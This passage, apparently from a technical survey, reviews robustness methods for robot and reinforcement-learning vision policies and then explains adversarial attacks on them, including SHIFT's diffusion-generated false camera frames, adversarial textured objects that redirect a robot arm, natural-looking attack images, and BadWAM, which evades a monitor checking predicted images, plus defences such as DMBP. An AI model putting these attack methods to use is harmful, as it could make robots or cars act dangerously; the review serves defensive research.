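PAIR-VLA beat PPO in all eight comparisons, by an average of 9.10 points for OpenVLA and 16.62 for π0.5. When eight distracting objects were present, OpenVLA succeeded in 72% of episodes with PAIR-VLA and 56% with PPO, and π0.5 succeeded in 33% with PAIR-VLA and 21% with PPO.

Most of π0.5's gain comes from the invariance term, which alone added 12.6 points. The sensitivity term alone added only 1.7 points, and success with new target positions, the change it is meant to address, was slightly lower than with PPO. That drop is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with the term rewarding any difference in action.

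Adding the sensitivity term to the invariance term raised success by another 4 points on average, almost entirely from tests with new textures and lighting, where the right action stays the same. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to follow the target also helps a policy ignore its surroundings, which is plausible. However, when they varied the strength of the invariance term alone, α = 1 worked best and raised success by more than 10 points in every test. PAIR-VLA used α = 4 for π0.5, so the sensitivity term may add less when the invariance term is well tuned.

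The lighting results are the clearest case of transfer. The light never changed during training or in the altered copies, yet PAIR-VLA raised success under new lighting by 8 points for OpenVLA and 23 for π0.5. The invariance term alone accounted for 16 of those 23 points.

PAIR-VLA also took fewer training steps than PPO. In scenes like those used in training, OpenVLA reached 90% success within 80 steps with PAIR-VLA, compared with about 240 with PPO. Each step requires more computation, though, because the policy has to process the two extra images.

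Peng and colleagues compared PAIR-VLA only with ordinary PPO. They did not test PPO with the altered backgrounds as simple image augmentation, so some of the benefit may come from showing the policy more backgrounds rather than from the loss. Their camera experiment partly addresses this. During training, the policy saw camera rotations of 0 to 20 degrees, and the task-preserving copy showed the same scene from another angle. PAIR-VLA and PPO both succeeded about 70% of the time within this range. At 24 degrees, PAIR-VLA succeeded in 38.3% of episodes and PPO in 27.9%, and at 28 degrees the rates were 32.9% and 20.6%. Comparing the views therefore helped beyond the training range, although PAIR-VLA's success rate still fell by nearly half 4 degrees outside it.

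The method needs a mask of the robot, target and plate for every image, and a way to move the target and render the scene again. The simulator provides both. On real recordings, a segmentation network could supply the masks, with some errors. Moving the target would require an image edit that also gets its shadows and hidden surfaces right. Nobody has yet shown that policies trained with PAIR-VLA keep their advantage on a real robot.

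*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) makes a similar comparison in imitation learning. It pairs two camera views of the same physical state, trains the policy to produce the demonstrated action from both, and penalises differences between its predictions. The method covers only the invariance half of PAIR-VLA.

### Grouping states by their consequences

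Bisimulation is an older approach that gets the distinction from the reward, without anyone having to label the changes. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to next states that are also bisimilar. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of [(1 − w) |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + w W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a))]

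Here R is the reward, P is the distribution of next states, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the future. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The car at the crosswalk receives 1 for each step forward and −100 for a collision. If dusk changes only the image, the distance between the crosswalk at noon and the same crosswalk at dusk is 0. Driving on at an occupied crosswalk earns 1 on the first step and −100 on the second, while at an empty one it earns 1 on both. With w = 0.9, the distance between the occupied and empty crosswalks at the second step is at least 0.1 × 101 = 10.1, so their distance at the first step, where the rewards are still equal, is at least 0.9 × 10.1 ≈ 9.1.

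Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used this idea to train an image encoder. Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), draws pairs of past observations and minimizes

(‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γW₂(P̂₁, P̂₂))²

where z₁ and z₂ are the encodings, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, and P̂₁ and P̂₂ are a learned model's predictions of the next encodings. W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for the model's Gaussian predictions. The distance between two encodings thus comes to reflect how differently the two situations turn out.

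DBC considers only the actions the current policy takes, because the maximum over all actions is too hard to compute for images. This can merge states that the policy needs to distinguish. A car that brakes forever at every crosswalk receives the same rewards whether or not a pedestrian is there, so under that policy the distance between the two states is 0. The bisimulation loss therefore doesn't preserve the difference between them, although exploration may reveal it and the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss also trains the encoder.

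In the original tests, DBC did much better than earlier methods when natural videos played behind simulated robots. In a simulated highway drive, it averaged 179 metres, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm without the bisimulation loss, and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and its own next encoding. However, DBC's crashes were more violent than DeepMDP's.

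A much larger re-evaluation, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), found little benefit from the metric. It tested DBC, four related methods, SAC and DeepMDP on 34 simulated control tasks, with 370 combinations of task and distraction. DBC consistently performed worst, while SAC and DeepMDP performed well. The greyscale background videos used in most earlier work were hardly more difficult than plain backgrounds.

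Luo and colleagues also measured the encoders directly. They call denoising perfect if an encoder gives identical encodings to observations that differ only in irrelevant details and different encodings to observations that differ in relevant ones. Their score is

(N − P) / (N + P)

where P is the average distance between encodings of the same relevant state with different distractions, and N is the average distance between encodings of randomly chosen observations. If P is 1 and N is 4, the score is 0.6. An encoder that gives every image nearly the same encoding gets no credit for a small P, because N is small too.

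This score was generally lower when the encoder was trained with the metric loss alone than when it learned to predict its own next output. Adding the metric loss to that prediction usually brought no improvement. Much of the success in earlier studies may therefore have come from the prediction losses and normalisation used alongside the metric. Researchers still use bisimulation. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), for example, adds it to a world model for planning.

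Even an exact metric captures only what affects the training reward. The DBC paper notes that an encoder trained for walking would ignore objects that a robot might later have to pick up. Similarly, if the reward depends only on whether the mug reaches the shelf, the metric does not require the encoder to represent a glass that the arm knocks over on the way, unless the glass affects the mug's delivery.

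### Making the policy less sensitive to every small change

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, apply a penalty to the policy itself, without sorting changes into types. Their method fine-tunes a VLA with a PPO objective and a reward for success, and adds two penalties:

R_Jac = E[min(‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖², G)]

R_smooth = E[‖μ_new(s) − μ_old(s)‖²]

The first, the Jacobian penalty, measures how quickly the log-probability of an action changes as the observation s changes, up to a limit G. The second measures how far an update moves the policy's average action, μ, and is meant to stabilize training and help with errors in carrying out actions. So only the Jacobian penalty concerns altered images.

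A theorem motivates the penalties. If perturbations stay within ε and the policy's sensitivity is at most λ, the loss of return relative to an expert grows at most in proportion to

H L_f^H (e₀ + λε)

where H is the number of steps, e₀ is the policy's initial error, and L_f limits how much the environment magnifies a difference in one step. Reducing λ lowers the bound. But if L_f is 1.1 and an episode lasts 100 steps, the factor L_f^H is already about 13,800, so the theorem gives a reason to reduce sensitivity but no useful guarantee.

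The tests altered the camera images of LIBERO tasks by shifting, rotating or recolouring them, or by hiding or erasing parts of them. RobustVLA averaged 82.5% success, compared with 80.8% for RIPT-VLA, the best reinforcement-learning baseline, and 80.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, the best imitation baseline. Its largest gain over RIPT-VLA was under rotation, where it reached 82.6% compared with 79.0%. For the other four changes, the gain was between 0.5 and 2.6 points.

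When the researchers combined image rotation with noise in the actions, RobustVLA succeeded in 78.7% of episodes and RIPT-VLA in 78.2%. A version that also raised the noise during training when the policy did well, and lowered it when the policy did poorly, reached 82.1%. In that test, adjusting the noise helped more than the penalties did.

None of these tests moved the target, so they could not show whether RobustVLA makes a policy less responsive to the target's position. In principle it could. If a mug moves 4 centimetres, the grasp must move by the same amount, so the policy must respond to the pixels that show the mug. The Jacobian penalty discourages this response as much as a response to the colour of the table, and only the task reward favours keeping it. The penalty is better suited to sensor noise, where every small change is irrelevant.

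### Correcting the visual features after a change

Sometimes a policy that can produce the right movement fails because moving the camera has distorted the features it receives. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on π0.5, a policy trained by imitation. They froze the policy and trained only a small correction to the output of its image encoder, using one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint.

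Their simplest method, feature token modulation (FTM), rescales and shifts each feature:

F′ = (1 + u) ⊙ F + v

where F contains the features, u and v are learned, and ⊙ multiplies them element by element. Suppose a feature normally has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 after the camera moves. Setting both u and v to −0.5 halves the feature and subtracts 0.5, which restores the original values. With 2,048 features, FTM has only 4,096 learned numbers.

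Feature linear adaptation (FLA) makes the correction inside the encoder. It adds BA, the product of two much smaller matrices, to each weight matrix W, which takes 4.7 million learned parameters in total. The comparison method, LoRA, applies the same kind of update to the whole policy and needs 467 million.

| π0.5 | New camera position | New lighting | New texture | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
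| Without adaptation | 48.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| FTM | 87.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| FLA | 90.8% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| LoRA on the whole policy | 90.3% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.5% |

Recovering almost 39 points with 4,096 numbers is strong evidence that π0.5 had kept most of the skill it needed. Li and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly in how the encoder represents space. The result is consistent with that, but correcting a policy's input can also compensate for weaknesses in later parts of the policy. Under the other three changes, π0.5 already succeeded in more than 93% of episodes, so those tests provide little information about the method.

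Both corrections work only after a change has happened, because somebody must notice that the camera has moved and record new demonstrations. This is reasonable for a camera on a new mount but not for one that shifts during an episode. Li and colleagues also used FLA on a real arm with five tasks and report consistent success after one demonstration. They report a 90.7% success rate with imperfect demonstrations but don't break it down by task.

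Their theoretical argument assumes that the right action is the same before and after the change. Correcting the new features to match the old ones helps only when that is true. If a mug has moved and the correction maps it back to its old position, the arm will reach for the wrong place.

### What the designer has to specify

The type of change alone does not determine whether a policy's output should change, as camera movement shows. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) trains a model that predicts both actions and future images, and requires only the actions and other quantities that the camera cannot affect to match across views. The predicted images have to change with the camera. The actions match because the robot's commands use coordinates fixed to its base. Some recent systems use camera coordinates instead, so the numbers that describe the same physical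 movement change when the camera moves. Training such a policy to keep its output constant would teach it the wrong movement.

For a robot arm that fetches a mug, the designer's statement might look like this:

| Change | Does the right action change? |
|---|---|
| New tablecloth | No |
| Extra cup away from the arm's path | No |
| Extra cup in the arm's path | Yes, the arm must go around it |
| Mug a few centimetres to the left | Yes |
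| Camera moved, commands in base coordinates | No |
| Camera moved, commands in camera coordinates | Yes |

The case in the third row could be a problem for PAIR-VLA, because its task-preserving copy removes every distracting object, including any that blocks the arm's path. The invariance term would then train the arm to move as if the path were clear. A designer could leave such scenes out of the comparison, or use a motion planner to check whether the distracting object changes the path.

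This statement can also guide data collection. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) describes a method that varies a scene without changing the task, measures which variations alter a trained policy's actions, and selects diverse examples of the most disruptive ones for further training. A policy that already ignores the tablecloth but reacts to the extra cup then gets more examples with cups. The labels must be correct, or the measurement would count a justified reaction to a cup in the path as a fault.

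PAIR-VLA trains the arm to follow the image, so the statement also has to cover an attacker who makes the target appear to have moved when it hasn't.

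## Attacking a policy with generated observations

An attacker who controls the camera feed can replace an image with a generated one in which a pedestrian is missing or a mug has moved. A better network could still find the pedestrian in an image with imperceptible pixel noise, but not in a generated image of an empty crosswalk. To recognise the danger in that case, the policy needs other information, such as earlier frames or a second sensor.

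Sun and colleagues developed SHIFT, an attack of this kind on reinforcement learning policies. In one experiment, a PPO policy played Pong with DMBP, the defence that uses a diffusion model to estimate the true image. The policy scored 20.8 out of a possible 21 under norm-bounded noise, but −12.3 when SHIFT generated every frame.

### How SHIFT makes a false image

SHIFT needs two networks, both trained on recordings of ordinary play. The first, a diffusion model, learns to generate the next frame from the last few frames and actions. Some training examples leave out this history, so the model also learns what frames look like in general. The second is the autoencoder whose reconstruction error measures realism.

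During the attack, each false frame starts as pure noise, x, and the program repeats four steps until the noise is gone:

1. The diffusion model estimates the finished image x̂ to which the current x would lead.
2. The program changes x in the direction that most quickly lowers Q(s, π(x̂)), where s is the true state and π(x̂) is the action the policy would take on receiving x̂.
3. The diffusion model removes some of the noise. It combines its noise estimates with and without the recent history h:

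   ε = Γ ε(x, h) + (1 − Γ) ε(x)

   A larger Γ makes the frame follow more closely from the history.
4. The program adjusts x to lower the autoencoder's reproduction error.

The second step evaluates the action in the true state because its consequences occur there. In the invented example of the car at the crosswalk, the car waits if the image shows the pedestrian, which is worth 4.6, and drives on if it doesn't, which is worth −89. The program therefore moves the unfinished image towards one without a pedestrian, although nobody specified that the pedestrian should disappear.

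Strengthening this guidance makes the policy choose different actions more often but makes the images less realistic. In an experiment without the fourth step, the reproduction error was much higher.

Sun and colleagues derive a formula for combining guidance from the history with guidance from the action values. The derivation uses the action value in place of a probability and takes its logarithm, which is undefined for negative values. In Pong, action values are negative whenever the agent is likely to lose more points than it wins. The program uses the gradient of the action value itself, so the formula motivates the method but doesn't describe it exactly.

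The attacker needs a new diffusion model for each environment but not for each policy, so Sun and colleagues call SHIFT "policy-agnostic". The term can mislead, because the attack still uses the victim's action values each time it guides the generation of an image.

SHIFT can also concentrate on the moments when a wrong action does the most harm. It measures the importance of a state as

max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

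and attacks only the states where this difference is largest, up to a fixed share of all steps. In the crosswalk example, the difference is about 94 when a pedestrian is on the road and 1 when the road is empty.

### Altering the scene or inventing a sequence of events

SHIFT has two versions, which differ in the history they give the diffusion model. SHIFT-O uses the true recent frames, so the false image resembles the true scene except where the guidance has changed it. In the AirSim driving simulator, it removed pedestrians and bicycles from a crosswalk and left the rest of the street in place. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, it added a car, which made the agent hold back.

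SHIFT-I generates each false frame from the frames that the agent has observed, including earlier false ones. It also withholds the agent's last action from the diffusion model, which allows a wider range of next frames. Each false frame continues the previous one, so the agent observes a consistent but invented sequence of events. In AirSim, the false camera images showed that the car had passed the crosswalk when it had not yet reached it.

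The versions also differ in the images the agent receives between attacks. If SHIFT-O attacks a quarter of the steps, the agent receives the true image at all the others. SHIFT-I keeps generating images at the other steps, without steering them towards bad actions, because a sudden return to the true scene would reveal the deception. An agent that SHIFT-I attacks at a quarter of the steps may therefore receive no true image after the first attack.

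### Results in six environments

Sun and colleagues attacked DQN policies in four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and AirSim. They tested the policies without a defence and with each of five defences. Three of these, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, train the policy to withstand small pixel changes. The fourth, DP-DQN, from Sun and Zheng, combines a diffusion model with their cautious rule for choosing actions. The fifth is DMBP. Every score is an average over 10 runs. The table shows the clean score of the undefended DQN and the scores of DMBP under attack.

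| Environment | Clean DQN | SHIFT-O, every step | SHIFT-O, a quarter of steps | SHIFT-I, every step | SHIFT-I, a quarter of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 | −20.2 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −184.8 | 65.4 | −302.0 | −256.2 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 20 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 240 | 4,300 | 0 | 80 |

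Without a defence, constant SHIFT-O lowered the DQN's score to −21.0 in Pong, 1.2 in Freeway and 9.8 in AirSim. DMBP therefore helped in all three environments but did not restore normal play in any.

Sun and colleagues state that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers return by more than 50% in various environments. With SHIFT-I at a quarter of steps, DMBP does lose more than half of the clean score in all six environments, but the claim is too broad for the other settings. In Freeway, DMBP scored 35% below the clean score under constant SHIFT-O and 44% below it under constant SHIFT-I. In AirSim, it scored 48% below under constant SHIFT-O. With SHIFT-O at a quarter of steps, DMBP still scored 31.0 in Freeway, only 9% below the clean score, and 65.4 in Doom, 10 points below.

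These losses are differences between the scores of a defended policy and an undefended one, because Sun and colleagues report clean scores for DMBP only with PPO policies. With those policies, the defence itself lowered the clean score by less than one point, so the comparison is probably fair.

The frequency of SHIFT-O's attacks matters much more in some games than in others. In Doom, DMBP scored 65.2 when SHIFT-O attacked half the steps and −184.8 when it attacked all of them, which suggests that a true image every few steps was enough for the agent to recover. Scores under the constant attack also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 232 between runs. In Pong, attacking only 15% of the steps reduced the score from 21 to −0.6. A single well-timed false frame can make the agent miss the ball, and it cannot win back the lost point by playing correctly afterward.

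By contrast, SHIFT-I did more damage in Freeway when it steered a quarter of the images (14.6) than when it steered all of them (19.2). Much of the harm may therefore come from hiding the true scene from the agent rather than from the choice of false images. An agent that watched a recording of somebody else's game would also play badly. Sun and colleagues do not report a test of SHIFT-I without steering, which would show how much the steering adds.

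The results also aren't a fair ranking of the defences, because in Pong, Freeway and Doom, Sun and colleagues used weaker guidance against SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN than against DMBP and DP-DQN.

SHIFT also works against policies other than DQNs. On a simulated motorway with continuous steering, a PPO policy with DMBP scored 22.5 without an attack and 16.8 under an earlier norm-bounded attack. Constant SHIFT-O reduced its score to 4.4, and constant SHIFT-I reduced it to 2.5.

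### The attacker's access and the victims' limits

SHIFT assumes an attacker that observes the true state at every step, knows the policy and every defence in use, can practise in a clean copy of the environment, and can replace the camera image before it reaches the policy. Somebody with this much control over a real car could often do harm more simply, for instance by changing the steering commands. The results are best read as a worst case for the policy, not as an estimate of how likely such an attack is.

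Generating one false image takes about 0.2 seconds on a desktop graphics card, ten times as long as computing norm-bounded noise, and a larger image would take longer. Sun and colleagues consider 0.2 seconds fast enough for real-time use, though a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 3 metres in that time.

The victim policies, by contrast, had little information. All of the DQN policies received one 84 by 84 pixel greyscale frame at a time, whereas Mnih and colleagues gave their DQN four. When a policy receives only one frame, a false frame only has to look right by itself. DMBP and DP-DQN do use the last four frames, so their results are stronger evidence for the attack than those of the other policies.

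Some of the policies also played poorly. The undefended DQN scored 680 in BankHeist and 13,500 in RoadRunner, while the DQNs of Oikarinen and colleagues scored 1,326 and 43,390. A modern driving system with several colour cameras would be harder to attack, because the attacker would have to generate larger images that are consistent with each other. If the system also had a radar, the attacker would have to falsify its readings too.

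### A proposed trade-off between three properties

Sun and colleagues judge an attack by whether it changes the meaning of the image and by two kinds of consistency. *History alignment* concerns consistency with what the agent observed before. Let H be the last few observations and D(s̃) the set of valid states nearest to the false image s̃. The false image is aligned with the history if

Pr(Sₜ ∈ D(s̃) | H) > 0

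which means that the depicted state could have followed what the agent observed, given its policy. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames breaks this condition.

*Trajectory faithfulness* concerns consistency with what really happened. The agent's recent observations oᵢ are faithful if their total distance from the true images sᵢ stays under a limit δ:

Σ ‖oᵢ − sᵢ‖₂ ≤ δ, summed over the last few steps

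The agent cannot check this condition without access to the true state, but even one true image would make a long unfaithful sequence obvious. Because the condition uses pixel distances, moving the ball in the simplified Pong frame counts as more faithful than harmlessly brightening the frame.

Sun and colleagues propose that existing attacks can achieve only two of the three properties, which they call a fundamental "trilemma". Small pixel noise is aligned and faithful but doesn't change the meaning of the observation. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays close to the true scene, but objects may vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and keeps its generated observations consistent with each other, but they drift away from the true scene.

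The measurements behind this proposal come from one game, Freeway, and one defence, DP-DQN. Sun and colleagues measure alignment with the Wasserstein distance between the brightness patterns of successive images, and faithfulness with SSIM and LPIPS. The table shows averages, with standard deviations for the Wasserstein distance.

| Attack | Score | Actions changed | SSIM | LPIPS | Wasserstein distance (× 0.001) |
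|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 1/255 (PGD) | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.81 ± 0.1 |
| Noise up to 15/255 (PGD) | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 | 0.167 | 1.63 ± 1.1 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.824 | 0.035 | 0.80 ± 0.2 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 0.605 | 0.074 | 0.80 ± 0.2 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.89 ± 0.3 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 | 0.018 | 0.84 ± 0.2 |

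The second and third columns are good evidence that guidance by action values works. Rotation changed the policy's action more often than SHIFT-O did, but SHIFT-O reduced the score more, so the errors it caused must have come at worse moments or been more harmful.

The evidence for a trade-off is much weaker. SHIFT-I is supposed to be better aligned than SHIFT-O, but their Wasserstein distances differ by only 0.05, well within the variation. SHIFT-O also has the best SSIM and LPIPS of all the attacks in the table, so these figures show little sign of a trade-off.

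The distance is a poor measure of alignment. A frozen image would score a perfect 0 even if the car were moving, and the distance changes very little when a small car vanishes from a large road. No column measures the change in meaning directly.

The trade-off also does not hold in every case. Suppose a pedestrian waiting at the kerb steps out, and the attacker shows the camera an image of the pedestrian still waiting. The false image changes the right action, could easily have followed the earlier images, and differs from the true image in only a few pixels. With a suitable limit δ, this attack meets all three definitions.

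A fully predictable environment does create a conflict, at least at the start of an attack, because if the true history allows only one next state, any false image that shows a different one breaks the alignment. Streets are not predictable in this sense. Sun and colleagues call finding an attack that better combines the three properties an open problem, and the trade-off is best understood as describing the methods available in 2025.

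### A real object that draws the robot towards it

Many attackers cannot intercept a camera feed but could leave an object where the camera will see it. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) designed such an object, a mustard bottle with a texture computed for the attack. Their target was a robot with a camera on its wrist. They had trained its policy, a small network, with PPO in simulation to reach for a can of tomato soup.

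Unlike in a SHIFT attack, the camera image is accurate. The bottle is there, the can hasn't moved, and the right action is still to reach for the can. As long as the bottle doesn't block the way, adding it is a task-preserving change, and a policy could in principle learn to ignore it.

A wrist camera makes the attack harder because the view changes whenever the arm moves. Lee and colleagues dealt with this as follows:

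1. They let the policy act for a few steps from many starting positions, with the bottle in view.
2. An ordinary simulator drew the scene, and a second renderer drew the bottle in a way that allows the program to calculate how each part of the texture affects the policy's action.
3. They changed the texture so that the gripper would point towards the bottle and move closer to it. A further term shifted the image regions that most influenced the policy from the can to the bottle.
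4. They began with distant views, which determine the broad pattern, and gradually moved to close ones, which determine the fine detail.

The texture took about five hours to compute on one graphics processor, and the attacker needed full access to the policy.

In simulation, the policy failed to reach the can in about 82% of episodes and went to the bottle instead in about 80%, from starting positions where it could otherwise succeed. The attack had to draw the gripper towards the bottle to be this effective. When Lee and colleagues optimised the texture just to disturb the policy's actions, the policy failed in only 15% of episodes, because the bottle soon left the camera's view and the arm recovered.

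A flat printed pattern made in the same way as the bottle redirected the gripper in 73% of episodes when seen almost straight on, compared with 78% for the bottle. At angles of 60 to 70 degrees, the rates were 15% for the pattern and 40% for the bottle, because a flat surface looks much narrower from the side.

The texture also worked on networks it was not designed for. Policies with three other image encoders failed in 70% to 78% of episodes, compared with 81% for the original. Bright light in the simulator made little difference, with a failure rate of 85%, but dim light reduced the rate to 72%.

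Lee and colleagues then made real cubes and cylinders with such textures and tested them on a Fetch robot. They ran 30 trials of each shape in two settings, A and B, with different targets. The robot reached its target if its gripper came within 10 centimetres of it, so it did not have to grasp anything. In the table, "missed" is the share of trials in which the robot didn't reach its target, and "redirected" is the share in which it went to the adversarial object.

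| Condition | Setting A: missed | Setting A: redirected | Setting B: missed | Setting B: redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 73% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Cylinder | 77% | 73% | 63% | 53% |
| Dim light, three levels | 67–70% | 50–53% | 60–63% | 47–50% |
| Bright light, two levels | 73% | 53–57% | 67% | 50–53% |
| Light that keeps changing | 50% | 37% | 50% | 33% |
| Object moved during the trial | 60% | 47% | 50% | 40% |
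| Object 40–70% hidden | 57% | 43% | 50% | 37% |

Steady dim or bright light hardly weakened the attack, partly because Lee and colleagues had randomly varied the light while computing the textures for the real robot. Changing light from a monitor next to the scene weakened it the most. The direction of the effect was the same in both settings, but with about 30 trials per condition, the margin of error on its size is about 17 points.

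Lee and colleagues report no real-world trials with plain objects in the same places, so some of the misses may be ordinary failures of a policy trained in simulation. The redirected trials are harder to explain this way, because the gripper ended up at the attacker's object in at least half of the trials under usual conditions.

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts an adversarial texture on the object the robot has to handle, so the robot must look at it to do its task. The attack targeted vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learn by imitation, and made them fail in up to 96.7% of episodes. Plain colour changes and random noise did far less harm, so tests with ordinary recoloured objects would not have revealed the weakness.

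### Natural-looking attacks on robots and cars

Textures computed this way often look strange, so a person may notice and remove them. Since SHIFT, several groups have used diffusion models to make physical attacks look ordinary. The attacks on robots have mostly targeted VLAs trained by imitation, which are a different kind of policy from SHIFT's.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao et al., 2026) introduces DURA, a method that generates a small picture that could lie on a table. DURA adds some noise to an ordinary picture and then removes it step by step, adjusting the picture at each step so that the robot carries out a chosen action, such as standing still. To keep the picture natural, DURA repeatedly mixes in the version that the diffusion model would have produced without an attack.

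DURA also works when the attacker knows nothing about the policy's internals. The attacker tries many variants of the picture, records the policy's action for each, and moves towards the variants whose actions are closest to the chosen action. With the default settings this takes about 205,000 queries per picture, so the attacker needs a copy of the policy or prolonged, unrestricted access to it.

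In LIBERO, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of episodes with no picture, 39.5% with an ordinary picture and 86.0% with a DURA picture. The attack therefore added about 46 points over an ordinary picture, less than the 86% that the paper reports as its success rate. For π0-FAST, another VLA, the three failure rates were 14.5%, 20.8% and 100%. A real robot arm stopped when the printed picture was placed in view, continued when it was removed, and stopped again when it was put back. Han and colleagues demonstrated this on one task and give no success rate for it.

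*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates textures that could pass for a tablecloth. A diffusion model turns a text prompt and starting noise into a texture, and a second network proposes the starting noise. This second network is trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and receives higher rewards for textures that change the robot's attention and movements or make it fail. The attacked policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, were trained by imitation.

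The generated textures made the policies fail in 57.9% of the simulated episodes they otherwise completed. Randomly chosen natural textures caused failure in 19.7%, and the best of three earlier patch attacks did so in 44.7%. A detector calibrated on ordinary scenes flagged 45% of the images with generated textures but at least 97.5% of those with the earlier patches.

The effect varied widely. OpenVLA-OFT failed in every otherwise successful episode in one group of tasks, while π0.5 failed in only 20.7% of such episodes in another. When Xia and colleagues chose textures using five tasks and tested them on five others, π0.5's failure rate was 34.7%.

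These tests always placed the texture in the same upper-left region of the image, so they do not show how well a real tablecloth would work. In the comparison condition, a plain-coloured area filled the same region, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% to 90% of episodes, depending on the group of tasks. Fei and colleagues measured a 97.1% success rate for OpenVLA-OFT in clean scenes, so the plain area alone may have lowered the success rate.

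*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to find shadows and wet surfaces that mislead a car's map-building network. A planner uses this network's output to choose a route, though the network itself is not a policy. The method starts from a real camera image and generates nearby variations while holding the layout of the road fixed, so the right route stays the same. SHIFT, in contrast, usually changes the content on which the right action depends.

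The generated conditions suppressed 57.7% of the road boundaries the network would otherwise have detected. Pixel noise suppressed more, 72%, but it could not make the network detect false ones. The generated images added an average of 1.88 false boundaries per scene, and the planner made needless stops in 33% of cases. Two vision-language models classified 80% to 84% of the generated images as realistic, compared with at least 96% of real ones. Wang and colleagues also chalked rough outlines of some patterns onto a closed road, and the network's errors changed in the intended direction.

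Researchers are also developing attacks that use small pixel changes. *BadWAM* (2026) describes one against models that predict future images along with the robot's actions. A stealthy version aims to disrupt the actions while keeping the predicted images plausible, so a monitor that checks only those images would not detect the attack.

New training methods for robust policies don't necessarily address generated images. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) tests only attacks that keep each change within a fixed limit, and explicitly excludes diffusion-based attacks from its threat model.

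## Defending against plausible but false observations

A defence against false images can try to reconstruct the true image, test whether the received image is genuine, or compare it with information from other sources. Reconstruction works very well against pixel noise but much less well against SHIFT, whose images look like ordinary frames. The detectors that Sun and colleagues tried missed almost all of these images. A more reliable defence must use information the attacker cannot alter, or choose an action that is acceptable whatever the image shows.

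### DMBP: reconstruction from recent history

Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, designed their defence for policies that act on lists of sensor readings, such as a robot's joint angles. Sun and colleagues later used it with images. At each step it works as follows:

1. A diffusion model receives the current observation, the agent's last action and its own estimates of the recent true states.
2. It treats the observation as a noisy version of the true state and removes the noise step by step. An image generator would start from pure noise, but DMBP starts from the observation.
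3. It does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results.
4. The policy acts on this average, and DMBP stores it for the next step.

Each DMBP estimate depends on earlier ones, so errors can build up. The usual way to train a diffusion model would make this worse, because it would supply true past states that DMBP doesn't have in use. Yang and Xu instead train the model over several consecutive steps, giving it its own estimates as history. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, sequences longer than six steps brought almost no further gain.

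The DMBP experiments used policies from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings with rewards. The table shows scores for one such method, Diffusion QL, trained on expert recordings. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. The noise level is 0.05 for HalfCheetah and Hopper and 0.10 for Walker2d.

| Simulated robot | Clean | Random noise | Random noise, DMBP | Adversarial noise | Adversarial noise, DMBP |
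|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.9 | 4.8 | 75.2 | 4.3 | 62.9 |
| Hopper | 104.9 | 38.2 | 84.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Walker2d | 109.6 | 93.3 | 109.1 | 36.6 | 88.2 |

DMBP helped greatly in five of the six cases, but hardly at all against adversarial noise in Hopper. The adversary was also fairly weak. It drew 20 random perturbations and used the one that changed the policy's action the most after denoising.

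Errors that stay the same from step to step are harder to remove. If a position sensor always reads 10 metres too far north, both the readings and the movement between them are plausible. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) tests DMBP against such offsets and reports that it does poorly by itself because it relies on knowing the true initial state. The study therefore estimates the offset with a separate forecasting model and subtracts it before DMBP removes the remaining noise. It also notes that users have to set the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and strength of noise.

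### DP-DQN: several reconstructions and a cautious policy

DP-DQN, by Sun and Zheng, produces several possible true images instead of one average. Its diffusion model learns from clean game frames. When an observation arrives, the program adds a little noise to it and then denoises it several times, which gives a set M of reconstructed frames. The agent chooses the action whose worst value over M is highest. Training uses the same rule, with the target

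y = r + γ maxₐ min Q(m, a), with the minimum over all m in the next observation's set M

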